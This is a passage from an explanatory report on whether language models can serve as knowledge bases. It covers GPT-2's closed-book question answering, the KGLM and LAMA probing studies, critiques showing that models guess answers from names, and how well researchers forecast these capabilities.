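# Language models as knowledge bases, 2019 to 2026, and what the episode says about capability surprise

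## Terms, scores and the meaning of capability surprise

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. For years, language models were used mainly inside larger systems, such as those for speech recognition and machine translation. Around 2019, researchers began to measure how well these models could recall facts. They found that a model trained only to fill in words could often complete a sentence about the world correctly without searching an encyclopedia or a database. This raised the question of whether language models could replace knowledge bases, the structured stores of facts that computer scientists had been building for decades, for some purposes. Researchers have run experiments on that question ever since, and some recorded their expectations beforehand, so we can check how far the results departed from informed opinion.

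### Knowledge bases and language models

A knowledge base holds facts in a form that a program can query exactly. The usual unit is the triple, a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). To find Dante's birthplace, a user submits (Dante, born-in, X), and the system returns whatever matches X. Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database linked to Wikipedia, stores millions of facts in roughly this way.

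Queries have to match the database's wording exactly. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) points out that if the relation is stored as works-for and the user asks for is-working-for, the query returns nothing. Filling the database is also laborious. When the facts come from ordinary prose, one program has to find the names, another works out which pronouns and descriptions refer to the same person, a third matches each name to an entry, and a fourth classifies the relation. These programs often need hand-labelled examples, and early mistakes carry through to the end.

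A language model consists of parameters (also called weights), which are numbers that training adjusts. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 340 million of them in its larger version, and OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, has 1.5 billion. Neither model contains a table of facts, so whatever it has learned about Dante is somewhere in those numbers. During training, a word is withheld from a text and the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. An optimization procedure then changes the parameters slightly so that the withheld word would get a higher probability next time. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, repeats this over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the same model further on examples of one task, such as questions paired with answers. This takes much less computing time. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that any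 of its fine-tuning results can be reproduced in an hour or less on one specialized Google processor.

GPT-2 and BERT differ in which word the training procedure withholds. For GPT-2 it is always the next one. The model, in the words of OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), "was trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole passage of *n* words:

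$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends only on the words to the left. "Florence" is therefore a good continuation of "Dante was born in", but so are "1265" and "the".

BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hides most of them, and has the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. In "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", the words after the gap make it nearly certain that a place belongs there. BERT can use those words, unlike a next-word model. Devlin and colleagues considered this a large advantage and argued that left-to-right training could badly hurt performance on tasks such as question answering. However, BERT outputs one prediction for each token of its input, which works for filling a one-word gap but is poorly suited to writing an answer of unknown length. The later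 experiments on answering questions from memory mostly use models that generate text.

### Why predicting words rewards storing facts

Nobody asks the model for facts during pre-training, but the way its predictions are scored pushes it to store them. The penalty for each withheld word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. In the earlier example of the gap before "in the year 1265", a model that has learned English grammar and the habits of biographers, but nothing about Dante, might spread its probability evenly over 1,000 towns (the numbers here are made up). Its penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A model that gives Florence a probability of one half has a penalty of about 0.7. Grammar can't produce this improvement, because "Pisa" is just as grammatical, so the model needs some association in its parameters between Dante and Florence. A large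 collection of text contains an enormous number of gaps like this one.

The idea was in print before BERT or GPT-2 existed. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues wrote in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) that language models trained on vast amounts of data "compactly extract knowledge encoded in the training data". They cited models trained on film subtitles that could give basic answers to questions about object colors and about people.

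The incentive favors whatever the text contains, so it rewards a popular error as much as a truth. It also favors any shortcut that works. Petroni and colleagues caution that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur near which places, without any real understanding. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) note in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a given fact, and offers no direct way to correct or delete one afterwards. A knowledge base stores the facts entered into it and allows each to be corrected or deleted directly.

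### Ways of asking

The simplest way to query a language model for a fact is a cloze test, a sentence with a blank in it. The term goes back to a 1953 paper by Wilson Taylor, which also inspired BERT's training task. Petroni and colleagues used cloze tests to build LAMA, a measure of factual knowledge. They wrote one template for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", filled in the subject and left the object blank. By their definition, a model "knows" the fact if it predicts the missing object. The model needs no fine-tuning because the test has the same form as pre-training. BERT scored about as well on LAMA as a knowledge base that software had extracted from text.

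People rarely ask for facts as fill-in-the-blank sentences, however. Roberts and colleagues compared answering ordinary questions to taking school exams. In closed-book question answering, the model receives only the question and must answer from its parameters. The facts it can produce this way are its parametric knowledge. In open-book question answering, the system may also search a collection of documents or a database. A language model that retrieves relevant text and conditions its answer on it is a retrieval-augmented model. Reading comprehension is easier than either, because the system is given a passage that contains the answer.

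Three sets of questions recur in this research. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) presents real, anonymized Google searches, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia pages. WebQuestions, from *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (Berant, Chou and colleagues, 2013), also consists of web searches, but its answers come from entries in Freebase, a knowledge base. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has about 95,000 questions that enthusiasts wrote for trivia and quiz-league websites, such as "What is solid CO2 commonly called?"

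None of the three was originally designed to test memory. Joshi and colleagues, for instance, wanted to test reading, so they supplied an average of six supporting documents per question. Closed-book tests use the same questions without the documents.

### How the scores work

Petroni and colleagues list BERT's five most probable words for the blank in "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". In order, they are Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. The correct answer is Florence. Precision at 1, or P@1, is 1 if the top-ranked word is correct and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. P@10 is 1 if the correct word is anywhere in the top ten, so here it is 1. For "Adolphe Adam died in ___", BERT correctly ranked Paris first, so both scores are 1. Over the two sentences, P@1 averages 50% and P@10 averages 100%. P@1 counts the Conti answer as a miss even though the log probabilities of Rome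 and Florence were identical to one decimal place.

Exact match is the usual score when a model writes out its answer. It comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test, and is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer after a program removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Roberts and colleagues also convert everything to lower case and delete extra spaces. If the question is "Where was Conti born?" and the only reference answer is "Florence", then "florence." scores 1. "Florence, Italy" scores 0, and so does "Rome", even if the model gave "Florence" nearly as high a probability.

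That last zero reflects a weakness in the measure. Roberts and colleagues' model lost credit for answering "April 15th" where the reference was "April 15". For the question "where does the us launch space shuttles from", the only accepted answer was "florida", so the name of a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center counted as an error. Even people scored only 77.0% on this measure in *SQuAD*, which compared one person's answers with those of others who had read the same passage.

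Closed-book scores need yet another standard of comparison, because nobody remembers everything. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, provides one in a footnote. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, tried 100 randomly chosen questions from Natural Questions under the same conditions as the model. He scored 17, or 14 by a strict count. One person is a tiny sample, but his result suggests that a closed-book score of 30% on this set would be strong.

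P@1 and exact match measure different things, so a forecast of one is of little use for predicting the other. LAMA uses P@1, and the model ranks about 21,000 single tokens that always include the answer. Exact match in closed-book question answering requires the model to produce the whole answer, whatever its length, in an acceptable wording.

### Capability surprise

In the cases that follow, capability surprise means a gap between what informed people had predicted in writing and what a system proved able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains why such gaps are likely with language models in particular. As developers add data, parameters and computing power, a model's average prediction error per word falls along a smooth curve that they can forecast well, but performance on a single task can change abruptly. On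 three-digit addition, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. Researchers dispute how sharp such jumps really are. According to the paper, any one task is a tiny part of everything the model can output, so performance on it can change a lot with little effect on the average, much as daily weather varies more than the seasons do. Recalling the birthplaces of Italian composers is also a tiny part of that output.

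People can fail to foresee several things about a model, the most basic being that it has an ability at all. Ganguli and colleagues stress that a language model accepts any input, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to type something that requires it. BERT could recall facts without anyone having designed a feature for it, and the extent of that recall would have been hard to see without a test such as LAMA.

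People may also know about an ability but misjudge its strength. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which random guessing earns 25%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1% by June 2022, but it reached 67.5%, so they underestimated the gain by nearly half.

Until recently, hardly anyone made scorable forecasts of when a capability would appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) says a proper forecast needs a date stated in advance, a margin of error, and a count of false alarms on training runs where the ability never appears. Without these, it argues, an indicator is "weather lore". The researchers tested their own warning rule blind on two kinds of training run that they had not used to design it. The ability appeared within the forecast range in all 10 runs of one kind and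 9 of 10 of the other. The rule raised no false alarms on 18 further runs in which the researchers had deliberately blocked the ability, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%.

Finally, the model may stay the same while people get better at drawing out what it can do. The prompts, fine-tuning and other procedures they use are called elicitation. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic they liked, so the game had always given access to GPT-3's full range of abilities. For facts, the corresponding distinction is between encoding (whether the parameters hold the fact) and recall (whether the model produces it when asked). A low score may reflect a failure of either. Petroni and colleagues treat their LAMA scores as a lower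 bound because rewording a fill-in-the-blank prompt sometimes produced better results.

A result can be a surprise in one of these respects and not in another. Anyone who had read Jozefowicz and colleagues' 2016 paper had seen the claim that language models pick up facts, but could still have been badly wrong about how many facts models would learn, how soon, or whether fine-tuning would bring out more.

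An expectation counts in this report only if someone wrote it down before the result was known. It is then compared with what later experiments measured, as far as possible on the same task and under the same conditions. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) remark that it surprised many people that next-word prediction led to factual recall, among other abilities. They may well be right, but the remark doesn't count because they wrote it years afterwards. Petroni and colleagues call BERT's recall "surprisingly strong" in the same paper that reports it, which shows how the result struck them but not what they would have predicted a year earlier. Silence does not count as a prediction of failure, and neither does an admission of uncertainty. For example, Radford and colleagues wrote in February 2019 that it was "not clear where the ceiling is with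 finetuning" for GPT-2, which no score after fine-tuning, high or low, would have contradicted.

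## What researchers expected up to mid-2019

Before 2019, researchers building systems to answer factual questions usually gave them a knowledge base or a collection of documents to search. They used machine learning to find the right entry or sentence and did not rely on the trained model to store facts. Researchers could choose this design without predicting that the alternative would fail, but between 2016 and mid-2019 several groups did argue in writing that language models were a poor place to keep facts.

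### Filling a knowledge base from text

Knowledge bases have gaps, but ordinary prose contains much of the missing information. A yearly competition at the Text Analysis Conference tested how well programs could fill the gaps. Each team received a large collection of news articles and forum posts, along with incomplete triples such as (Apple, founded-by, X). Its program had to find X and supply a sentence as evidence. Adel and Schütze describe their 2015 entry in *Type-aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Slot Filling* (2019).

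Their program first collects other names for Apple, such as "Apple Inc", and searches for documents that contain any of them. Entity linking then matches each mention of the name to a Wikipedia page, and the program drops documents about some other Apple. In the 100 best remaining documents, it works out which pronouns and descriptions refer to the company or to a person, so that it doesn't miss a sentence beginning with "He". Entity recognition labels the names in those sentences by type, such as person, organization or place, which yields a list of candidate founders. Finally, a relation classifier examines each candidate in its sentence. Given "Steve Jobs started Apple", it has to recognize that "started" means "founded".

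Adel and Schütze measured how many correct answers the early steps lose. After the document search, 79% were still within reach, and only 60% by the time the candidates got to the classifier. The competition used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of a system's answers that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of correct answers that it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With a perfect classifier, *P* would be 1 and *R* about 0.6, so the system could not have scored above 75%. In 2015, the winning team, from Stanford, scored 31% and the median team 15%. Questions that needed two lookups, such as when Apple's founders were born, were harder still. One of the best versions of Adel and Schütze's system scored 30% on the first lookup and 7% on the second.

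They also examined 120 of their system's wrong answers and attributed 61% to the classifier. One sentence reported that Mikhail Kalashnikov, the rifle designer, had died in his home city of Izhevsk, "1,300 km east of Moscow", but the system recorded Moscow as the place of death. Pronouns caused few of these wrong answers, but an unresolved pronoun can also make a system miss an answer. *Impact of Coreference Resolution on Slot Filling* (2017) lists such failures among the most important sources of error.

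BERT later matched an automatically extracted knowledge base on LAMA, but these scores show that automatic extraction still missed many facts at the time.

### Searching Wikipedia and reading the results

Other researchers built systems that answered questions directly from documents, without a knowledge base. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, considered knowledge bases too sparse and too rigid for a system meant to answer questions on any subject. Their system, DrQA, used the plain text of about 5 million English Wikipedia articles.

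DrQA has two parts, a retriever and a reader. Suppose the question is "Who wrote the film Gigli?" The retriever scores every article by the words and word pairs it shares with the question. A rare word such as "Gigli" counts for much more than a common one such as "film". This part involves no machine learning. It passes the five best articles to the reader, a neural network that Chen and colleagues trained mainly on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test. For each word in a paragraph, the reader computes one score for how likely the answer is to start there and another for how likely it is to end there. It then selects the stretch of text, from word *i* to word *j*, with the highest product:

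$$P_{\text{start}}(i)\times P_{\text{end}}(j),\qquad i\le j\le i+15$$

The article on *Gigli* describes it as a film "written and directed by Martin Brest". To answer correctly, the reader must mark "Martin" as the start of the answer and "Brest" as the end. The reader can only copy text from the articles it is given, so it cannot answer correctly if the retriever finds no article that contains the answer.

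Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy their system lost when it had to search for the relevant text. On SQuAD, its reader scored 69.5% exact match when given the paragraph on which each question was based, 49.4% with the whole article, and 27.1% with all of Wikipedia. The retriever found an article containing the answer for 77.8% of the questions, so the reader got only about a third of those right. Part of the drop comes from the questions, because people wrote them while looking at a particular paragraph and many are ambiguous without it.

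More varied training data raised the full-Wikipedia score to 29.8%. On WebQuestions, the same version of DrQA scored 20.7%, while YodaQA, which could also consult Freebase, scored 39.8%, partly because the answers to WebQuestions come from Freebase. Still, in 2017 a good system with all of Wikipedia available answered most questions wrongly, so a model working from memory didn't have to be very accurate to compete.

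### Doubts in writing

In *A Neural Knowledge Language Model* (2016), Ahn, Choi and colleagues made the earliest clear prediction that memory would not be enough. They granted that models trained on very large collections of text had shown some ability to store facts, but claimed that feeding more text to a bigger model "hardly results in a good knowledge language model".

Their main reason was that facts consist largely of rare words. Language models of the time usually had a fixed vocabulary of common words and replaced everything else with a single marker for "unknown". Such a model could write that Kanye West was someone's husband but could not name his wife. Enlarging the vocabulary slowed training, and the model still had few examples of most names to learn from. Ahn and colleagues added that some facts change, such as who is president of the United States, and that some require reasoning.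 A model might be trained on Barack Obama's year of birth many times and still be unable to complete a sentence about his age.

GPT-2 avoided the vocabulary problem by building words out of smaller pieces. Radford and colleagues explain that it can therefore assign a probability to any string of text, including a name it has never seen. The objections about scarce examples and changing facts still applied.

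*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, November 2018) made a similar argument about chatbots. It said that the usual models "generate and hope", meaning that they produce a reply from their parameters without looking up any facts. The researchers built a chatbot that retrieves Wikipedia sentences before it replies. They did not test question answering, but remarked in passing that for this task "it is clear that retrieving and conditioning knowledge is vital".

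Both groups expected more progress from connecting models to sources of facts than from making the models larger. Neither named a score or a date that a later result could contradict, though a 2016 survey had asked AI experts for dates.

### The knowledge graph language model

*Barack's Wife Hillary* contains the plainest statement of this view. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence published the paper in June 2019, four months after GPT-2 appeared. They wrote that traditional language models can remember only facts seen in training and "often have difficulty recalling them". Their example was AWD-LSTM, a strong model at the time, trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles. One article contained a sentence about the video game Super Mario Land and its console, the Game Boy. Given the beginning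 of that sentence, the model assigned a higher probability to "PlayStation" than to "Game Boy".

"Barack's Wife Hillary: Using Knowledge Graphs for Fact-Aware Language Modeling" (2019) concluded that "regular language models would not be able to generate factual text" and needed an external source. Its training set had only 600 articles, in which the average entity appeared fewer than five times. The conclusion is reasonable for a training set that small, but weaker for a model like GPT-2, which was trained on more than 8 million documents that could mention the same entity thousands of times.

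Their solution, the knowledge graph language model or KGLM, writes one word at a time but can copy from Wikidata. (A knowledge graph is a knowledge base viewed as a network, with entities as points and relations as the links between them.) As the text grows, the program keeps a smaller local graph of the entities mentioned so far and every triple about them. Suppose the text so far introduces Super Mario Land as a video game from 1989 and breaks off after "developed and published by". The next word is then produced as follows:

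1. The network computes the probabilities that the next word is an ordinary word, the name of something new, or the name of something linked to an entity in the local graph. Here the third is the most probable.
2. It selects an entity already mentioned, Super Mario Land, and one of its relations, publisher. The triple in Wikidata gives Nintendo.
3. It computes probabilities for the words in its normal vocabulary and for the words in Wikidata's names for Nintendo, and "Nintendo" comes out on top.
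4. The triples about Nintendo join the local graph, where they can supply a later word.

The same word can result from different choices of entities. The probability of a text **x** is therefore a sum over every possible set of choices *E*:

$$p(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{E}p(\mathbf{x},E)$$

There are far too many sets to add up, so the researchers estimated the sum from a sample.

This design lets a person correct a fact by editing the graph. When the researchers changed Obama's date of birth from August 4, 1961 to March 21, 2013, the model's completion changed to match.

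To compare KGLM with other models, the researchers wrote one sentence template for each of six relations, much as Petroni and colleagues did for LAMA a few months later. They checked by hand whether the first word each model produced was correct. AWD-LSTM scored zero on all six relations. The table gives the percentages for KGLM and for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. KGLM appears twice because in one test the researchers told it which Wikidata entity the sentence was about, and in the other a program had to identify it.

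| Relation | Smallest GPT-2 | KGLM, entity found by program | KGLM, entity supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Place of birth | 14 | 85 | 94 |
| Date of birth | 8 | 61 | 65 |
| Spouse | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| State in which a city lies | 62 | 4 | 9 |
| Author of a book | 0 | 25 | 61 |
| Average | 15.3 | 29.3 | 38.5 |

KGLM's average is about twice GPT-2's, and without the question about cities and states the gap would be much wider, at 34% to 6%. But KGLM had the facts available in Wikidata, while GPT-2 had only its parameters. Strikingly, GPT-2 still did better on capitals and on cities, two relations that come up constantly in ordinary text. The researchers attribute KGLM's failure there to choosing the wrong relation from the graph.

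The scoring may also have understated GPT-2's factual knowledge. GPT-2 continued "Ulysses is a book that was written by" with "a", which is a reasonable next word but doesn't show whether the model had stored the name James Joyce. In other cases, the scoring could overstate that knowledge. GPT-2 began the birth dates of both Richard Nixon and Barack Obama with "January", which is right for Nixon and wrong for Obama, so the correct answer may have been a default that happened to be right.

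### Early signs that models remembered facts

Evidence for the opposite view had been accumulating since at least 2015, though little of it was quantitative. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Its only task was to predict the next line from the previous one. They then asked it questions, most of which were not in the training data. Its answers included that the sky is blue and a cat has four legs, but also that a spider has three legs, a centipede has eight, and Bill Clinton is a billionaire.

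Vinyals and Le wrote that they were surprised the model could remember facts "without any explicit knowledge representation component". But in the same paper they called the lack of general world knowledge an obvious limitation of the approach. They published a selection of conversations but no score for factual accuracy, so readers could not tell how often the model's factual answers were right.

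The 2016 remark by Jozefowicz and colleagues that language models extract knowledge from their training data is weaker evidence than it seems. It appears in the introduction and is based on the film-subtitle models, including the one by Vinyals, who was an author of both papers. The paper's experiments measure how well a model predicts the next word in a standard collection of sentences, and none of them tests factual knowledge.

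Radford and colleagues cite two further results from 2018 in their GPT-2 paper. They credit Liu and colleagues with noticing that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to translate names between languages, and they say this helped inspire their own work. The other result is Trinh and Le's progress on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program must use common sense to decide what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In both cases a language model learned something that nobody had set out to teach it, but neither result tested recall of facts about the world.

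The skeptics knew much of this evidence. The KGLM researchers cite both Vinyals and Le and Trinh and Le as showing that language models have "some degree of common-sense reasoning and basic knowledge". So the two sides largely agreed about the results so far, but disagreed about how much further language models could go. Settling that required measuring recall in models of different sizes.

### GPT-2 on Natural Questions

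Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on factual questions in February 2019. They showed it a few sample questions with answers, so that it would reply briefly, and then asked it a question from the Natural Questions dataset. They didn't fine-tune it or give it any documents. They had also removed every Wikipedia page from its training data, although the reference answers come from Wikipedia, so GPT-2 had to have learned each fact from some other web page.

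GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly by exact match. As a baseline, Radford and colleagues used a simple program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question (who, what, where and so on), which scored 1.0%. The smallest of their four models did no better. The largest had about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest and answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly.

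GPT-2 was more likely to be right when it assigned its answer a high probability. It was right on 63.1% of the 1% of questions where it was most confident, and on about 3.5% of the rest. Its 30 most confident answers include 22 correct ones, such as Charles Darwin for the author of *On the Origin of Species*. The eight errors include California as the largest US state and Janet Yellen, herself a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as the person who appoints the chair. The most confident 1% of answers contributed only about 0.6 percentage points of GPT-2's 4.1% overall accuracy.

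The 4.1% can be seen as simply a poor score. Radford and colleagues called it "much, much worse" than the 30 to 50% of systems that combine searching with reading. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (Alberti, Lee and Collins, 2019), which they cite for that range, reports scores of 31.5% for a system using DrQA's reader, 35.1% for a second system and 52.1% for one using BERT.

The comparison is only approximate. All three systems received the Wikipedia page that went with each question, so they never had to search for it, and DrQA's results on SQuAD show how much easier that makes the task. The scores are also F1 rather than exact match, on a version of the test that lets a system decline to answer. A single human annotator scored 57.5% by this measure. The gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it, but they prevent us from stating it as a precise ratio.

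In *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (November 2019), Andrews and Witteveen found GPT-2's ability to answer questions "striking" but gave more weight to its poor score. They objected that GPT-2 had answered only about 1% of the questions both confidently and correctly, and that even this had required a huge model and long training. They doubted that storing facts in parameters was a practical way to absorb a large knowledge base. In their own experiment, they placed relevant Wikipedia sentences before each question, and the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 rose from 0.84% to 3.29% without further training.

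The other reading is based on the trend across model sizes. Radford and colleagues favored it, at least as an explanation of past failures. They wrote that the difference between their models suggested that capacity (the number of parameters) had been "a major factor in the poor performance of neural systems" on such questions. They did not predict what a larger model would score.

Predicting how large a model would have to be to score 30% meant choosing between curves, and at least two fit the smallest and largest models exactly. The reported figures imply a score of about 0.8% for the smallest model. If each doubling in size multiplies the score by the same factor, that factor is about 1.57, and a model would reach 30% at roughly 33 billion parameters, which was large but conceivable in 2019. If each doubling instead adds the same number of percentage points, it adds about 0.9, and reaching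 30% would take nearly a billion billion parameters, which was impossible.

The KGLM researchers' comparison that June could not help to choose between them, because it included only the smallest of the four GPT-2 models. That model was the only one OpenAI had released when it published the paper in February, and it had done no better on Natural Questions than the trivial program.

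## The LAMA fill-in-the-blank test and the dispute over what it measured

In September 2019, three months after the KGLM paper, Petroni and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and University College London published LAMA (Language Model Analysis). It is much broader than the KGLM test and consists of about 51,000 statements, each with one word missing. The researchers tested six language models on it, including both sizes of BERT, but left out GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released the large version.

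BERT did well enough on the LAMA test that "Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" suggested language models might one day replace some knowledge bases. Other researchers soon objected that a model can fill in the right word without knowing the fact, and they built new versions of the test to find out how often that happened.

### One fact, from database to score

Mammootty is an Indian film actor whose native language is Malayalam. The triple for this fact is (Mammootty, native-language, Malayalam), and the relation's template turns it into "The native language of Mammootty is ___". BERT gave Malayalam a probability of about 0.8 and Tamil about 0.12. Telugu, English and Hindi each got less than 0.01. Malayalam ranked first, so P@1 for this fact is 1.

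Each model could choose only from the roughly 21,000 tokens that all six models had in common. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and ELMo's has about 800,000. Ranking the right word first is harder with more candidates, so the shared list made the comparison fairer. The top word also had to match the database exactly. BERT completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs" and lost the point because the database has "dog". It lost another for putting an Australian politician in the "Labour" party, which spells its name "Labor".

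Every answer has to be a single token, which rules out "New York" and most people's full names. Allowing longer answers would require researchers to choose how many partial answers the program keeps and how it compares answers of different lengths. Petroni and colleagues thought these choices would obscure what they were trying to measure. The single-token limit makes the test narrower, but it can also make it easier, because the list of possible answers may contain only a few words of the right kind.

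"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" used handwritten templates and treated the scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, since better wording might bring out more facts. The scores are a lower bound only if models rarely give the right answer without having stored the fact. Most of the later dispute was about this assumption.

### BERT against an extracted knowledge base

The statements come from four sources. T-REx is a sample of Wikidata triples, with up to 1,000 for each of 41 relations. Google-RE covers people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death. ConceptNet contains common-sense statements, such as "Ravens can fly". The fourth source is SQuAD, from which the researchers rewrote 305 questions as statements with a blank.

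For comparison, the researchers built a knowledge base by running an existing relation-extraction program on the Wikipedia sentences known to express the test facts. They then looked up the answers in the triples it found. They also gave the program what they called an oracle for entity linking, which meant that if it found any triple with the right relation in a sentence, they treated the subject and object as correct, even when it had picked the wrong names. Another baseline always gave the most common answer for each relation, and it also had an unfair advantage because it took that answer from the test data. On the SQuAD statements, they compared the language models with DrQA, the system that searches Wikipedia, limited here to one-word answers.

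The table gives P@1 in percent for BERT-large, the larger version. For T-REx, Google-RE and ConceptNet, it is the average over relations.

| Source | Statements | BERT-large | Always the commonest answer | Rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 34,039 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 (extracted knowledge base) |
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 (extracted knowledge base) |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2 | 4.8 | none |
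| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4 | none | 37.5 (DrQA) |

Without the oracle, the extraction program had to match names itself, and its score fell to 6.1% on T-REx and 1.2% on Google-RE. The researchers also gave the program more text, in case BERT had done well because it was trained on more, but the program's performance hardly changed. They tested only one off-the-shelf program, so BERT's near-tie with it is little evidence of how BERT compared with the best extraction systems of the time.

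BERT was also unusual among language models. On T-REx, the other four models scored below the 22.0% achieved by constant guessing. The best of them, Transformer-XL, scored 18.3%, and the two versions of ELMo scored 4.7% and 7.1%. A 2018 prediction that language models would be poor at recalling facts would have been right about most of the models in this test.

If the right word only has to be among the top ten, DrQA's lead on SQuAD shrinks, with DrQA at 63.5% and BERT at 57.1%. On T-REx, BERT ranked the right word in the top ten about 60% of the time and in the top hundred about 80%. Another program could use these near misses, but they are weaker evidence of stored facts, because a model that has learned only that the blank needs a language can get the right one into its top ten fairly often.

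BERT's average on T-REx also hides large differences between types of relation. In a one-to-one relation, each subject has one object and each object has one subject. In a many-to-one relation, each subject still has one object, but many subjects can share it, as thousands of people share Paris as a birthplace. In a many-to-many relation, a subject can also have several objects.

| Type of relation | Example | Relations | Facts | BERT-large | Extracted knowledge base | Always the commonest answer |
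|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | capital of | 2 | 937 | 74.5 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Many-to-one | place of birth | 23 | 20,006 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 23.9 |
| Many-to-many | shares border with | 16 | 13,096 | 24.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 |

BERT did best on the one-to-one relations, which cover less than 3% of the facts. There are only two, and both are about capitals, one being the reverse of the other. Without them, BERT's average falls to about 30% and the extracted knowledge base's rises to 35%, so the gap grows from 1.5 points to about 5. On many-to-many relations, BERT scored only 2.3 points higher than giving the same answer every time for each relation. The capitals are still strong evidence that BERT had learned some facts, because no single answer is right for more than a few of them.

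Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases extracted from text". Some readers soon stated the result more strongly. Two months later, Kassner and Schütze (2019) wrote in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* that such models outperform automatically extracted knowledge bases. That was true on Google-RE but not on T-REx, the much larger source. *BERTnesia* (2020), a study of how BERT acquires and forgets facts, says that these models memorize more facts than "some automatic knowledge bases", which is correct if it refers to the one built without the oracle. Both papers also described weaknesses in what BERT had learned.

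### Guessing from names

*BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares BERT to a friend at a quiz. Asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, the friend correctly says French. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, the friend says Italian. The friend scores 50% by guessing from the names, without knowing anything about the actors. BERT gave the same two answers. It also predicted Albanian for the French actress Orane Demazis and Kurdish for the French actor Kad Merad.

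To measure the effect, they removed the facts that a name gives away. One filter deleted a fact if the answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removed 81% of the facts about manufacturers and 24% of those about capitals, such as Aberdeen being the capital of Aberdeenshire. The other filter applied to people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. They gave BERT each part of a person's name in a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the correct answer was among BERT's top three words for any part of the name, they deleted the fact. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

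BERT's P@1 was 5 to 10 percentage points lower on the filtered set. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that BERT-base, the smaller version, fell from 31.1% to 21.8% on T-REx. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.8% on the same filtered facts, slightly better than BERT-base.

The Google-RE scores fit this explanation. A name can suggest where someone was born but not when, and BERT-large got 16.1% of birthplaces right but only 1.4% of birth dates. Dates may also be harder to learn, so the difference does not prove that BERT guessed the birthplaces from names.

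LAMA-UHN can't show how many of the deleted facts BERT had stored. The question about Jean Marais's language would be removed even for a person who knew that he spoke French. Because the filter relies on BERT's associations, it keeps people whose names lead BERT to a wrong answer and drops those whose names lead it to the right one. The lower score is therefore good reason to think the original was inflated, but it may overstate by how much.

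Poerner and colleagues granted that reasoning from names is a useful skill but objected to counting it as factual knowledge. They also built E-BERT, a modified BERT that replaces the pieces of a person's name with a vector (a list of numbers) learned from that person's Wikipedia page and its links. E-BERT answered French for all four actors and lost less accuracy on the filtered set, which suggests that scores on that set do reflect added knowledge. But *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists several systems that were also given information about entities and whose scores still dropped sharply on the filtered T-REx facts, including DKPLM, which fell from 32.0% to 22.9%.

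### Associations that ignore the rest of the sentence

Even when a name contains no clue to the answer, a model may have learned only that two words often appear together. Petroni and colleagues had found a hint of this. BERT was more accurate when the correct object was common in its training text, but they found no such link for the subject. If BERT were mainly recalling facts about particular people and places, one would expect it to do better on those that appeared more often in that text.

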